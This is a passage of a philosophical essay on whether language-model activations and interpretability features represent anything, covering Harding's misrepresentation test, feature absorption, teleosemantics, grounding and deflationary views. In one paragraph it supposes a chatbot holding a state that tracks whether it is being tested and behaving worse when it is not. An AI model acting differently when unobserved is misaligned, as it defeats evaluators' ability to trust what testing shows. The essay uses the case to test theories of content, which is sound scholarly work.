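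Assigning the content "coff" differs from the disjunction trick, which absorbs an awkward case into the content to save the state from error. The content "coffee or coffins" would only list the cases already seen, whereas "coff" is a single property that lets us predict new ones. The latent should also be active on "coffers", for example, if the model splits that word in the same way. The researchers found a similar pattern in a latent labelled with the word "Morocco" and related concepts, which was also active on "morsel" and "morals".

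The network would be making a real error if the latent's activity on "coffin" made the model more likely to mention beans and roasting, and silencing the latent on that word fixed this. Then "coffee" would fit the latent's effects, the correction would improve the text, and the activity would count as a misrepresentation under Harding's test.

The steering evidence is weaker than it looks because the intervention pushes the latent outside its normal range. As the paper describes it, steering adds to a latent's normal output that same output multiplied by a coefficient, so a coefficient of −1 would switch the latent off. The paper uses −20, which makes the output −19 times its normal value, although latents are never negative on their own. The paper also gives examples without estimating how often labels fail in this way.

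In another of its examples, the label was "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", and the latent was strongly active on a photographer's exposure settings. Steering it negatively made the model avoid the word "exposure" when it wrote about photography. The researchers suggest that the latent may combine several concepts, that the label may be wrong, or that the steering may have failed, but not that the network mistook a camera setting for a hazard.

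That seems reasonable, but it shows that people usually settle these cases by assuming the network is mostly right and adjusting the label. In an extreme case, a latent in layer 15 with a label about discussions of climate change is active on 96.67% of all tokens. Nobody would say that the network wrongly detects climate change nearly everywhere.

Automatic labelling treats every mismatch between a label and a latent's activity as an error in the label, and lowers the label's score. Because it never counts a mismatch against the network, it can't detect misrepresentation. To find it, a researcher needs a standard that doesn't come from the latent's activity, such as whether the network's output was right.

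### Latents that stay silent

A latent can also be inactive on an input that its label covers. One cause is feature absorption, in which a more specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs.

A made-up example shows how training can produce it. Let N be the direction for "plural" and S the direction for everything distinctive about the word "scissors". N and S are perpendicular and have length 1. An ordinary plural noun has the vector N. "Scissors" is always plural, so its vector is N + S. A sparse autoencoder could use one latent for N and one for S. Both would be active on "scissors" at strength 1, for a total activation of 2.

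Alternatively, the second latent could point along the diagonal between N and S. Then only that latent is active on "scissors", with strength √2 (about 1.41). Both autoencoders reconstruct every vector perfectly, so the penalty on total activity favours the second autoencoder. Its "plural noun" latent is active on every plural noun except "scissors".

The network's activation vector still contains N at full strength, and later layers that read N will still favour "are". The latent is inactive because of how the autoencoder divided up the vector, though someone who looked only at the latent might think the network had failed to detect that "scissors" is plural. By Harding's test, there is no misrepresentation, because the output is already right and correcting the latent would not improve it.

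Real latents also fail, puzzlingly, to activate on inputs that match their labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* tested every latent with "coffee" in its label on a list of coffee-related terms. Only five of these latents, out of more than 150 across the network, activated on "macchiato". One labeled "words related to coffee" activated only on "frappuccino" and "arabica". Another, labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", did not activate on the word "coffee" by itself but did activate after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison.

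A label that is too broad, rather than absorption, could explain why a latent is inactive on these words. This is the likelier explanation for the drinks latent, because its label is also too narrow to cover poison. To show absorption, a researcher would have to find another latent that is active on those words and whose direction partly aligns with the inactive latent's. In the scissors example, the cosine similarity between the two latents' directions is 0.71.

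Absorption is therefore a reason not to infer an error from a single latent, whether it fires or stays silent. Before calling its silence a mistake, a researcher has to check whether the information is missing from the network or only from that latent.

### Intervention without correctness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt versions of all three of Harding's criteria. They also state explicitly that representations are always of something and so have intentionality in the philosophical sense, though this doesn't imply any conscious relationship to what is represented.

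They sum up each criterion in causal terms. Information means that features in the input cause the representations, and use means that the representations cause the model's behaviour. Misrepresentation, they say, means that representations "can be causally intervened on". They add that anything that can represent must also be able to misrepresent.

The causal summary leaves out correctness. A researcher can intervene on any activation in any network, including one with random weights, so every activation would pass. The summary would also make the third criterion redundant, because the use criterion already requires an intervention with a predictable effect.

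Their detailed test is better than the summary. The test is to copy activations that carry information about a property from one input into another input that lacks the property. If this predictably makes the model more likely to mistake the second input for one with the property, the property is misrepresentable. For instance, copying the activations that carry grammatical number from "The keys to the cabinet" into "The key to the cabinet" might make the model favour "are".

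Changing the activations leaves the subject of the second sentence singular, so the altered state can be wrong about the subject's grammatical number. If this didn't count as a mistake, the test would show only that copying the state makes "are" more probable.

By copying in activations from elsewhere, this test can show that a state could be wrong even if it is right about every input in the task. Harding's test would find no misrepresentation in such a state, because her operational definition detects only errors that have actually happened, even though her criterion requires just the possibility of error.

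But when a researcher causes an error by copying activations from one input to another, the error is weaker evidence that the copied state is false. A stagehand with a smoke machine can make an audience wrongly believe that the theatre is on fire, but the smoke itself isn't mistaken. Copying activations shows that a state can cause errors in later layers, and it takes a further argument to show that the state itself is false. Harding also worries that this method assumes the network represented the second input correctly, which is often what is in doubt.

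### Whether representation requires the possibility of error

Yetman does not include misrepresentation among the conditions for representation. Yetman takes a misrepresentation criterion to rest on the idea that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. But an accurate map also reliably leads to failure if it is held the wrong way round.

Success is also possible with an inaccurate representation. If a map of Toronto shows the highways correctly but gets everything else wrong, someone who drives across the city using only the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map. Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves, so a test for representation doesn't need to mention error. A footnote adds that knowledge represents but can't be false.

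The example counts against Harding's operational definition. Correcting a side street on the map that the driver never uses won't improve the trip, so the definition wrongly implies that the map doesn't misrepresent that street. It would be better to treat improvement after correction as evidence of misrepresentation than as its definition.

It's much less clear that the example counts against the criterion. Calling the map mostly inaccurate already holds it to a standard of correctness. The example shows that something can be wrong without causing failure, but the criterion requires only that it can be wrong. Harding herself says that incorrect representations typically, but not always, make the system do worse. Yetman also wants representations to explain behaviour across many tasks, so the map should be tested on many trips around Toronto, and its mistakes would matter on most of them.

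Baker and colleagues mention a biological case with the same structure. An animal may do well with an internal state for "a predator is nearby" that is usually wrong, because fleeing needlessly does much less harm than failing to flee. If a needless flight does 1 unit of harm and an encounter with a predator does 100, the animal is better off fleeing whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. The state could be wrong nearly 99 times in 100 and still benefit the animal. Each false alarm still does a unit of harm, so the animal would be better off if any one of them were corrected. A state can therefore be useful overall and still sometimes be wrong in a way that Harding's test would detect.

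The point about knowledge can also be answered if, as is commonly held, knowing something involves believing it. Someone who knows that the milk is in the fridge has a belief that would have been false if a housemate had finished the milk. The belief would not then have been knowledge, but it would have been the same kind of state with the same content.

Dropping the criterion also creates a problem, as the nearest-noun state shows. That state carries information about the number of both the subject and the nearest noun. The network exploits it, and it plays a causal role in choosing verbs, which agree with both nouns in 900 sentences out of 1,000. So it plausibly meets all four of Yetman's conditions for each property. Given "The key to the cabinets", it would then represent the subject's number incorrectly and the nearest noun's number correctly. Yetman could accept this, since a state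 may have two contents. But if a researcher says that the network wrote "are" because it misread the subject, she is choosing one content over the other, and the four conditions give her no reason to.

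## What could fix the content of a network's internal states

The nearest-noun state was wrong about "The key to the cabinets" only if it was about the subject. Its correlations and effects are also consistent with its being about the nearest noun. As Millière and Buckner point out, choosing between these readings requires a theory of what the state is supposed to track, which probes and interventions can't supply by themselves.

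A metasemantic theory explains why a state or a word has the content it has. These theories differ over where content ultimately comes from. A knot in a handkerchief can mean "buy milk" only because its owner decided that it would. Its intentionality is derived, meaning that it comes from somebody's thoughts. The owner's thought about milk presumably has original intentionality, which doesn't depend on an interpreter. Philosophers who want to explain how anything came to have meaning must account for original intentionality, and it would be circular to do so by appealing to states that already mean something. The content of a neural network's states is easier to explain, because a theory can appeal to the thoughts of people, who existed before the networks did.

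### Text or world

Whether a subject is plural is a fact about the sentence the network receives. A text-only model receives words about the Golden Gate Bridge but has no other contact with it, so a state that tracks those words could be about the bridge or about a pattern in writing.

In 1990 Stevan Harnad described the grounding problem for programs that manipulate symbols. In his example, someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) poses the same problem for networks, which compute with vectors. Training places words that occur in similar contexts close together, so the vectors aren't arbitrary in the way that symbols usually are, but closeness is still only a relation between vectors.

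In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, two castaways send each other telegraph messages along an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and starts answering both castaways. The octopus has never come across a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to have meaning only for the castaways who read them.

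Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that cameras and microphones would not solve this. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would connect the word "dog" to the sight and sound of dogs. But it would still have only recordings, just as a language model has only text, and linking one internal representation to another does not determine what either is about. The recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière regard that as a difference of degree.

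### The function a state acquired in training

In teleosemantics, a state's content depends on its function, which is what evolution or learning preserved it to do. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and natural selection kept them because they did. Their function is to detect edges, so firing when no edge is present is an error.

Nicholas Shea's version, varitel semantics, applies more directly to machines. As Harding summarises it, a system has a *task function* when selection or learning has stabilised a robust behaviour of that system. One of its states represents a property when the two correlate and the correlation helps explain how the system performs that task. In the running example, the task is to predict the next word, and training kept the state because it helped with that prediction.

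This gives the nearest-noun state a definite content, but different versions of teleosemantics probably give it different contents. Ruth Millikan looks first at the parts of a system that use a state. The later layers respond to a plural reading by favouring "are", which usually reduces the training error only if the subject is plural. So the state should be about the subject, and it is wrong about "The key to the cabinets". Karen Neander puts more weight on the parts that produce the state, and they respond to the nearest noun. On her approach, the state could be correct about "cabinets", which happens to differ in number from the subject. Harding notes that theories like Neander's usually don't count a state as misrepresenting when the environment is unfavourable.

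Coelho Mollo and Millière use teleosemantics to argue that a text-only model can have states about the world. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions. A state must have the right causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. In a later blog post, they say that text meets the first condition because people who live in the world write it. The causal chain is indirect, as it is between most people and quarks or ancient cities.

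The selection condition is harder to meet. Training to predict the next word seems to reward a network only for tracking text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If this training rewards factual accuracy, it preserves states partly because they carry information about the world.

Much of this training, though, rewards the answer that a human rater prefers. When raters are right, a state that tracked their beliefs would earn as much reward as one that tracked the truth, and when they are wrong it would earn more. The argument is stronger where success depends on what happens in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention newer robot models trained on images, language, body positions and actions together, some of whose states persist because they help bring about a physical result.

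Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that teleosemantics earned its credibility by explaining animals without language, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. On this view, it loses its explanatory force for systems selected for producing adequate language. This is a fair criticism of direct comparisons with frogs and flies, but it doesn't rule out content about language itself, since a system selected for its language clearly has a use for a state that tracks grammatical number.

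A reader of the blog post raised the opposite worry, that the theory attributes content to too many systems. Engineers also tune an industrial controller until its internal states guide it well, so by the same reasoning those states would represent things too. A defender of the theory can accept this conclusion. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that having states with content doesn't require a mind or any understanding of language.

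### Why training is a hard case

Harding points out that a language model's task function is hard to identify because the model goes through several kinds of training with different objectives. An eye, by contrast, has had roughly one function for millions of years. BERT first learned to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence follows another, and in Harding's example it was then trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. If a state misclassifies "waltzes" during the grammar task, it isn't obvious which stage of training set the standard it failed to meet.

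The stages of training can also reward different answers. Suppose that 5% of writers would continue "The key to the cabinets" with "are". Next-word prediction rewards matching what people wrote, including their mistakes, so the ideal prediction gives "are" a probability of 5%. Fine-tuning for correct English would push that probability towards zero. A state that makes "are" slightly more probable after a plural attractor such as "cabinets" therefore functions correctly by the standard of next-word prediction but malfunctions by the standard of fine-tuning.

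In-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt (as a GPT model did with the rotated colour names), makes this harder still because it changes no weights. Harding thinks it is unclear whether such learning counts as stabilising a behaviour. If it doesn't, the model's states keep the functions they got in training, and an answer that fits the prompt may be wrong by the standard of those functions. One could reply that training selected the ability to adapt to prompts, so some states have the function of tracking whatever the prompt makes relevant. But then a state's content depends on the prompt as well as on its training history.

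Harding adds that selection also acts on whole models, because less successful ones soon fall out of use. Many current systems combine a language model with external memory, search and other tools. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content in such a system belongs to the model, to one of the model's parts or to the whole system over time. They suggest that different components may acquire their content through different histories.

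A network trained to predict words can contain states with more specific functions that contribute to the prediction. Similarly, natural selection favours reproduction, and hearts contribute to it by pumping blood. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from a language model's training objective that it only predicts words. This inference treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of it.

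### The purposes of designers and users

Networks are artefacts, and an artefact such as a corkscrew gets its purpose from the people who make and use it. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that content in AI systems also depends on the purposes of the people who make and use them. A system's "deployment function" is what people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has that function even if its makers trained it only to predict words.

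But nobody designs a network's individual states, and Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks therefore have no functions derived from anyone's intentions. The abstract's counterexample is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fractures. The Romans couldn't have imagined this, but they wanted the concrete to last in the sea, and the plates contribute to that, so the minerals have the function of forming plates. By the same reasoning, whatever a network's component does that contributes to the system's purpose is its function. If a component contributes by carrying information about a property, it misrepresents when it fails to carry that information.

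On this view, content depends on how people use a model now, which is usually what interpretability researchers care about. The drawback is that content can change while the network stays the same. One company might use a model to correct grammar, while a psychologist uses an identical copy to predict people's writing errors. If both copies treat the subject of "The key to the cabinets" as plural, that might be an error in the first copy and a success in the second.

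A more serious problem is that, on this theory, a state that contributes only to unwanted behaviour has no content. Suppose a chatbot contains a state that tracks whether someone is testing it, and the chatbot behaves worse when it isn't being tested. The state doesn't serve the purpose people deploy the chatbot for, so it has no deployment function. Yet a safety researcher would want to say that the model represents that this is a test. Teleosemantics can allow that claim, provided that training rewarded the difference in behaviour.

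### Structural correspondence

Theories of structural correspondence hold that internal states represent a domain when the relations between the states mirror the relations within the domain. A map represents a city partly because the distances on it match the distances between places. Similarly, a network could represent colours by placing its vector for red closer to the one for orange than to the one for green, since red is more similar to orange than to green.

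Language models acquire such structure from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2021 study by Liétard and colleagues, who tested several models. They tried to recover the coordinates of cities and countries, and whether two countries share a border. Every model did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. In another study, Patel and Pavlick drew small grid worlds with text characters and showed models which positions matched which words. The largest model, GPT-3, could then apply spatial terms missing from the examples and handle rotated grids.

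Correspondences are easy to find. Ten evenly spaced points in a line match ten temperatures, ten days or ten prices equally well, so the spacing alone can't determine which of them the points represent. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner therefore add that the system must exploit the correspondence, meaning that its success depends on it. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) also thinks that correspondence isn't enough by itself but can ground content if it plays the right role. He considers it a real empirical possibility that text-only models represent the world in this way, and sees their confinement to text as the main challenge.

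Requiring that the system exploit the correspondence makes the theory much more plausible but less independent. To say that a system succeeds because of a correspondence, one has to say what it succeeds at. That brings back the question of whether training, users or researchers set the task.

### Conceptual role

According to conceptual role semantics, a state's content comes from its relations to other states, especially the inferences it supports. "Bachelor" means what it does partly because one can infer "unmarried" from it. As Millière and Buckner recount, Piantadosi and Hill think language models can learn such roles, because text is full of evidence about them. They also point out that "perpetual motion machine" has a clear meaning although no such machine exists, so meaning can't always depend on contact with the thing a phrase refers to.

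This suits grammatical number well, because the plural state's place in the network depends on its relations to nouns, verbs and pronouns, all of which appear in text.

One objection is holism. If every relation contributes to content, adjusting a few weights could slightly change the content of everything. Another is that a state's actual role includes its effects on the sentences it gets wrong, so one needs a further reason to count only some of its effects as part of its meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that indefinitely many networks of ideas could be internally coherent, and coherence alone doesn't connect any of them to the actual world.

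Some defenders respond by adding a second factor to conceptual role, such as a causal link that determines reference. Others extend the roles beyond the system to include objects outside it. Harding calls these "long-armed" roles and thinks conceptual role semantics needs one of the two additions to cover properties of the world. With either addition, a state's content depends partly on things outside the network.

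### Membership of a linguistic community

People can refer to things they know almost nothing about. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* recalls Saul Kripke's example of a person whose only belief about Einstein is the false one that he invented the atomic bomb. This person still refers to Einstein when using his name. Kripke's explanation was that a name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that goes back to its first use for the person it names.

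Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's words could refer in the same way if the model belongs to a linguistic community with the right causal history. But Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and a model may have no intentions. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* objects more broadly that an expression can have many interpretations, that speakers' intentions select among them, and that language models lack such intentions.

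Several philosophers think this demands too much. As Millière and Buckner report, Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because it makes the model continue past patterns of use. Pepp thinks mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a name. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the words inherit their meaning from human text. But they also notice that a model can name part of a picture it has just drawn in text characters, and the model has no earlier use of that name to inherit.

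The main limitation for interpretability is that these theories are about words. If ChatGPT writes "Paris", the word may refer to Paris because English speakers use it that way. A vector in a middle layer isn't a word in English, and nobody uses it to communicate. A printed page can contain true sentences about Paris without the printing press having an internal state about the city. So even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right about what models write, a researcher needs a further argument to extend the result to activations.

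### Harding's stipulated task

Harding avoids choosing among these theories by letting the researcher stipulate the task, so a state's content is relative to that task. She gives two reasons. Even if models can represent the world, we would need a method to find out which of its features they represent. Even if nothing independent of human interpretation fixes the content of their states, representational explanations would still be useful, and we would need to know how to test them.

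These are good reasons for using her tests. But if one researcher stipulates that the task is grammatical agreement and another that it is predicting what people write, they can reach different verdicts about the same state, and the framework gives no reason to prefer either. It also leaves open whether the state was about anything before someone stipulated a task. Teleosemantics and its rivals are attempts to answer that question.

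### A board, or only sequences of moves?

Othello-GPT's internal states track which squares each player holds, but a sceptic could say that they are only about move sequences. Every transcript determines exactly one board position, so no probe or intervention can show whether a state represents "this square is mine" or "this transcript belongs to the set of sequences after which the square is mine", since the two always coincide.

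Teleosemantics gives some support to the view that the states represent the board. The states survived training because they helped to predict the next move, and transcripts have regularities because the game's rules operate on positions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think, more tentatively than in the case of fine-tuning, that prediction alone may be enough to fix such content in closed domains like this one. The states would track the position in a game, not a physical board, since a program could generate legal transcripts without one.

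The sceptic's long description also fits the training history, so the case for the position depends on its being the better explanation. I think it is, because it explains why so many different sequences lead to the same predictions, whereas a list of sequences only records that they do.

On a deployment account, the content of a network's internal states depends on what people use the network for. If they want it to make legal moves in a game, its states have to track the position.

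Structural correspondence gives only limited support to the claim that Othello-GPT's internal states represent the board. Othello's rules and starting position stay the same if the board is rotated by a half-turn or reflected in either long diagonal, so four ways of pairing the model's states with the squares preserve every relation in the game. The intended pairing comes from the players' notation, which fixes the square that "C4" names. Millière and Buckner call Othello-GPT a paradigm case of exploited correspondence, but they also report later evidence that it relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules instead of one coherent procedure. This evidence weakens the claim that the model has a map of the whole board.

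A state's conceptual role inside the network relates it only to other states and to moves, unless that role extends to actual games. The theory that a linguistic community fixes what words refer to could explain why the output "C4" refers to a square, but it doesn't cover the network's internal states.

Suppose a warehouse labels its shelves A1 to H8 and moves crates under rules that happen to match Othello's. Its logs could be identical to the transcripts of Othello games, and a network trained on them from the same random start would end up with the same weights as one trained on the transcripts. If the source of the training data helps to fix content, the warehouse network's states are about crates rather than discs, despite the identical weights.

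### Swampman and the identical network

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an exact physical copy of him. "Swampman" talks and behaves as Davidson did, but has no past. Davidson believed its words and thoughts would lack meaning.

The equivalent for networks is two identical files of weights, one produced by training and the other by chance. If each of GPT-2 Small's 124 million weights is stored in 16 bits, producing the file by chance would be as unlikely as guessing about 2 billion coin tosses correctly, so nobody will ever find such a file. But imagining one shows what each theory takes content to depend on.

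| What fixes content | Othello-GPT's states concern | States of the chance-made copy | Type of intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function acquired in training | Plausibly the game position | No content at first | Original |
| Purposes of designers and users | What the intended use requires | No content until people put it to use | Derived |
| Structural correspondence alone | Anything with the same structure | Same as the trained network | Original |
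| Exploited structural correspondence | Depends on what counts as success | Depends on what sets the task | Depends on what sets the task |
| Conceptual role within the network | Relations among moves | Same as the trained network | Original |
| Linguistic community | The theory covers only output words | The theory covers only output words | Derived, for output words |
| Task stipulated by a researcher | The position, if the task is legal play | Same, under the same stipulation | Left open; relative to the task |

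The word "original" in the first row is disputable, since people choose the training objective and often rate the answers. But breeders also chose which dogs to breed, and a sheepdog's perception of sheep doesn't get its content from the breeder's thoughts. Similarly, an engineer who rewards accurate prediction usually has no thoughts about the states that training produces. In a deployment account, by contrast, the standard comes from what people intend.

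Many people find the teleosemantic result hard to accept because the chance-made copy chooses "is" after "The key to the cabinets" whenever the trained network does, by the same internal steps. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, a participant named Ramana makes a similar objection about "swamp hearts", which form by chance but still pump. He thinks that anyone who denies them a function has missed the point of caring about functions.

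A defender of teleosemantics can say that the theory concerns actual systems, all of which have histories. The copy could also begin to acquire a history of selection if people kept it because its answers were useful. It would be odd, though, if the content of its states depended on how long people had kept it.

### What activations alone can't settle

If history or environment fixes content, two networks with identical weights can have states with different contents. Every probe, ablation and steering experiment would still give the same result on both networks when run with the same inputs and labels. Measuring activations alone would therefore not be enough to determine what a state represents.

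On a historical theory, activations alone don't settle what an internal state represents, but researchers rarely have only activations. They often also know something about the training data, the objective and how people use the model. Similarly, someone couldn't detect a perfect forgery of a banknote from its paper and ink, but could still find out where it came from. This is harder to do for a network when a company keeps its training data private, because an outsider can run every experiment on the weights and still lack relevant evidence about the network's history.

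Another reply is that interpretability needs only contents that explain behaviour. The trained network and its chance-made copy behave identically, so an explanation of how one selects a verb should work for the other. Williams and colleagues describe content as the task-relevant external condition that makes sense of the causal interactions inside the system. That description doesn't mention history, and *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* observes that interpretability's practical concerns are largely ahistorical.

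How well this reply works depends on which behaviour needs explaining. To explain why a model writes "Paris" after "The capital of France is", it may be enough to say that an internal state tracks a pattern in text. To explain why the model reliably gives *true* answers about capitals, we also have to mention the capitals themselves and how the text came to match them. The copy made by chance would give the same true answers, but only by luck.

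The choice between theories of content often makes little practical difference for grammatical number, because number is a property of the text itself. It matters more for claims that a model represents bridges, people or its own situation.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that some contents are partly or wholly "alien", because networks learn under pressures so unlike ours. A state might then have a definite content that no English word expresses, and a label such as "plural" or "Golden Gate Bridge" would only approximate it. Some philosophers doubt that these states have any definite content, and treat content as a gloss that researchers put on the mechanism.

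## Whether the words can be used without aboutness

Researchers may be able to use the words "represents" and "feature" without claiming that anything in a network is about anything, if they treat the content as something they assign themselves. Philosophers have proposed several ways of doing this for the brain sciences, where the dispute is older, and most of them also apply to neural networks.

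### The argument that the notions are intentional

1. Interpretability researchers explain what a network does by what its internal states stand for.
2. A state that stands for something has content.
3. A state with content has correctness conditions.

Saying that a state has content and can be right or wrong means saying that it is about something, so explanations that describe states this way are intentional.

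Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, defends something close to the first premise. One patient's leg kicks when a doctor taps the knee, while another patient kicks the doctor in revenge for an injection. The movements may look alike, but only the second can be explained by what the patient's inner states stand for. Grzankowski thinks interpretability can show whether a model's outputs can be explained in that way.

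He takes the details from Dretske, whose example is a thermostat. A metal strip bends as the room cools, which closes a circuit and turns on the boiler. This explains why the boiler came on just now, but not why someone connected the strip to it. They did so because the strip's shape indicates the temperature. Dretske called this second kind of cause a structuring cause. In the running example, the weights make the plural state favour "are", but training set the weights that way because the state tended to occur with plural subjects.

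The first premise isn't true of everything in the field, since someone can compress activations without explaining anything by what the activations stand for, but it only has to be true of some explanations. The second premise is close to a definition. The third needs a qualification, because something can have content without being true or false, as the name "Golden Gate Bridge" does. Similarly, a latent whose content is the bridge is neither right nor wrong until it is active on a passage and we take its activity to mean that the passage concerns the bridge.

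The conclusion is only about what the claims mean. "This house is haunted" is a claim about ghosts even if there aren't any. Likewise, someone who thinks no network has states with content can accept the argument and conclude that the explanations are false.

### Stipulating the thin sense

The simplest way to reject the first premise is to say that "represents" doesn't mean "stands for" in this field. Noam Chomsky held a similar view about cognitive science, as Egan recounts in *How to Think about Mental Content*. He thought that "representation" in a theory of vision shouldn't be read as "representation of" anything. On his view, an "edge representation" is a type of internal state, classified by its role in processing. ("Phillips screw" similarly names a type of screw without describing its relation to anyone called Phillips.) Chomsky wanted to keep words like "error" and "misrepresentation"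 out of the science of the mind because he thought they reflect our parochial interests.

Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, objects that intelligent systems have many kinds of intermediate states, and not all of them are representations. She also objects that theories of vision are supposed to explain how we see what is around us, and a notion of representation that has no relation to things we see, such as edges, can't connect the theory to that ability.

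The second objection matters more for interpretability. One way to check whether a researcher is using the thin sense is to replace the label with a number. "We halved the size of the plural representation" loses almost nothing if it becomes "We halved the size of representation 4,071". If we make the same change to "The model wrote 'are' because its plural feature was active on 'key'", the sentence still gives a cause of the output, but it no longer indicates the error, which is that the plural feature was active on a singular noun.

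### How psychologists and neuroscientists apply the word

Whether scientists use the thin sense is an empirical question. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers. They described recordings of the brain's response to pictures of faces and other things and, instead of asking for definitions, asked participants how much they agreed with six descriptions of that response, from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree").

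In the three intentional descriptions, the response represents the stimulus, is about it, or identifies it. In the two causal ones, it responds to the stimulus or processes it. In the last, it carries information about the stimulus. Each participant went through four studies in random order.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Result for "represents" or "misrepresents" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the recording came from one neuron or a whole brain area | No detectable difference among neuroscientists or psychologists |
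| 2 | Whether the area responded only to faces or also to houses | Psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces; the difference for neuroscientists was too small to count |
| 3 | Whether participants also learned that a wider brain network uses the response | No detectable difference |
| 4 | Nothing; the area responded to faces and, once, to a house | On average, neuroscientists and psychologists disagreed that it misrepresented the house |

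The great majority of participants said that cognition involves representations, but they were much less sure about particular cases. In the first study, the neuroscientists and psychologists accepted the causal and informational descriptions, while their average answer for the three intentional ones was "neither agree nor disagree". The answers clustered around the middle instead of splitting into two camps, so the participants seem to have been uncertain.

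Scientists' ratings for "represents" were close to those for "identifies" and far from those for "responds to", which counts against the idea that they use "represents" as another word for "responds to". However, evidence that the rest of the brain uses the response made no detectable difference to whether they called it a representation, and they didn't treat the response to the house as a misrepresentation. Favela and Machery take this as a sign that the concept is imprecise, perhaps too imprecise to separate representations from natural signs like smoke.

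The fourth study is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Participants who weren't sure that the area represented faces had little reason to say that it misrepresented a house, and a single stray response might be noise. Favela and Machery also excluded computer scientists when recruiting, so we don't know how interpretability researchers would answer.

### Egan's explanatory gloss

Egan keeps the ordinary meaning of "represents" but denies that content provides the explanation. One of her examples is a theory that the brain guides reaching by subtracting the hand's position from the target's. If the hand is at (2, 1) and a cup is at (5, 5), the difference is (3, 4), which gives the direction and distance to move. A sailor who knows where his ship and some buried treasure are relative to his home port could do the same subtraction to set a course.

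The mathematical description applies to both cases, and would still apply if the mechanism were in a different part of the brain or in a vat. Under this description the states stand for vectors, so they have what Egan calls mathematical content. She calls content about hands and cups cognitive content, and treats it as an "intentional gloss" that connects the mathematics to the ability we wanted to explain.

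Egan's main argument is a thought experiment. A visual mechanism on Earth has states that vary with the edges of objects. An exact duplicate exists on a planet where light behaves differently, so its states vary with shadows, which also help the organism to see. A textbook for both planets could describe the mechanism as representing "edgedows", a property that covers both. But readers on Earth would find that term less helpful than "edges", and she concludes that the choice of content depends on the readers' interests.

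Her view gives a simple answer to the puzzle about the nearest-noun state. The state follows the nearest noun, it affects the verb, and that noun usually has the same number as the subject. We can explain the network's successes and failures from these facts without saying what the state is about. Someone interested in grammar can describe the state as representing the subject's number, sometimes wrongly, while someone interested in the mechanism can describe it as representing the nearest noun's number.

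Egan therefore rejects the first premise, but the words remain intentional on her view because states have accuracy conditions within the gloss. A researcher who adopts her view can still say that a state misrepresents the subject, as long as she doesn't count this claim as part of the theory itself.

In the comments on Egan's *Brains Blog* precis of her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, a reader objected that the gloss comes in at the start. Studying a frog's "prey-catching mechanism" already involves interpreting it, and the interpretation guides which correlations seem worth studying. Egan agreed that theorists describe what they want to explain in intentional terms, but replied that the explanation doesn't have to be intentional too. That seems right, since an explanation of a ghost sighting starts from a report about a ghost but doesn't have to include a ghost.

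The objection is harder to answer when content helps to pick out the vehicle. Egan is a realist about vehicles, and Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, think this is hard to reconcile with her pragmatism about content. Neural networks show why it might be. A researcher often finds the "plural" direction by training a probe on sentences she has already labelled singular or plural. Egan could reply, correctly, that the direction has the same effects however anyone found it. But many other directions also have effects, and the researcher singles out this one because of the labels.

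*Troubles with mathematical contents* disputes the other half of the view, arguing that mathematical contents don't meet the usual standards for theories of content, such as picking out one definite content. For example, suppose a circuit's output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If high means "true", the circuit computes "and". If high means "false", it computes "or". So even the mathematical description depends partly on how someone chooses to read the voltages.

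Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, doubts that a view like this is a stable alternative. She suspects that, when pressed, it turns into a rival such as eliminativism, which denies that mental content exists, or naturalism, which looks for a natural basis for content. For instance, if the facts about the network in the noun example make "subject's number" a better gloss than "phase of the moon", those facts start to look like a naturalistic basis for content. If they don't, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the first gloss.

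### Representation as a useful fiction

A fictionalist says that representation talk is literally false but worth keeping, much as we can say Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street without believing that he existed. On this view, "the state represents a plural subject" means what it seems to mean, so the premises about content and correctness hold, but a researcher who says it isn't claiming that it is literally true.

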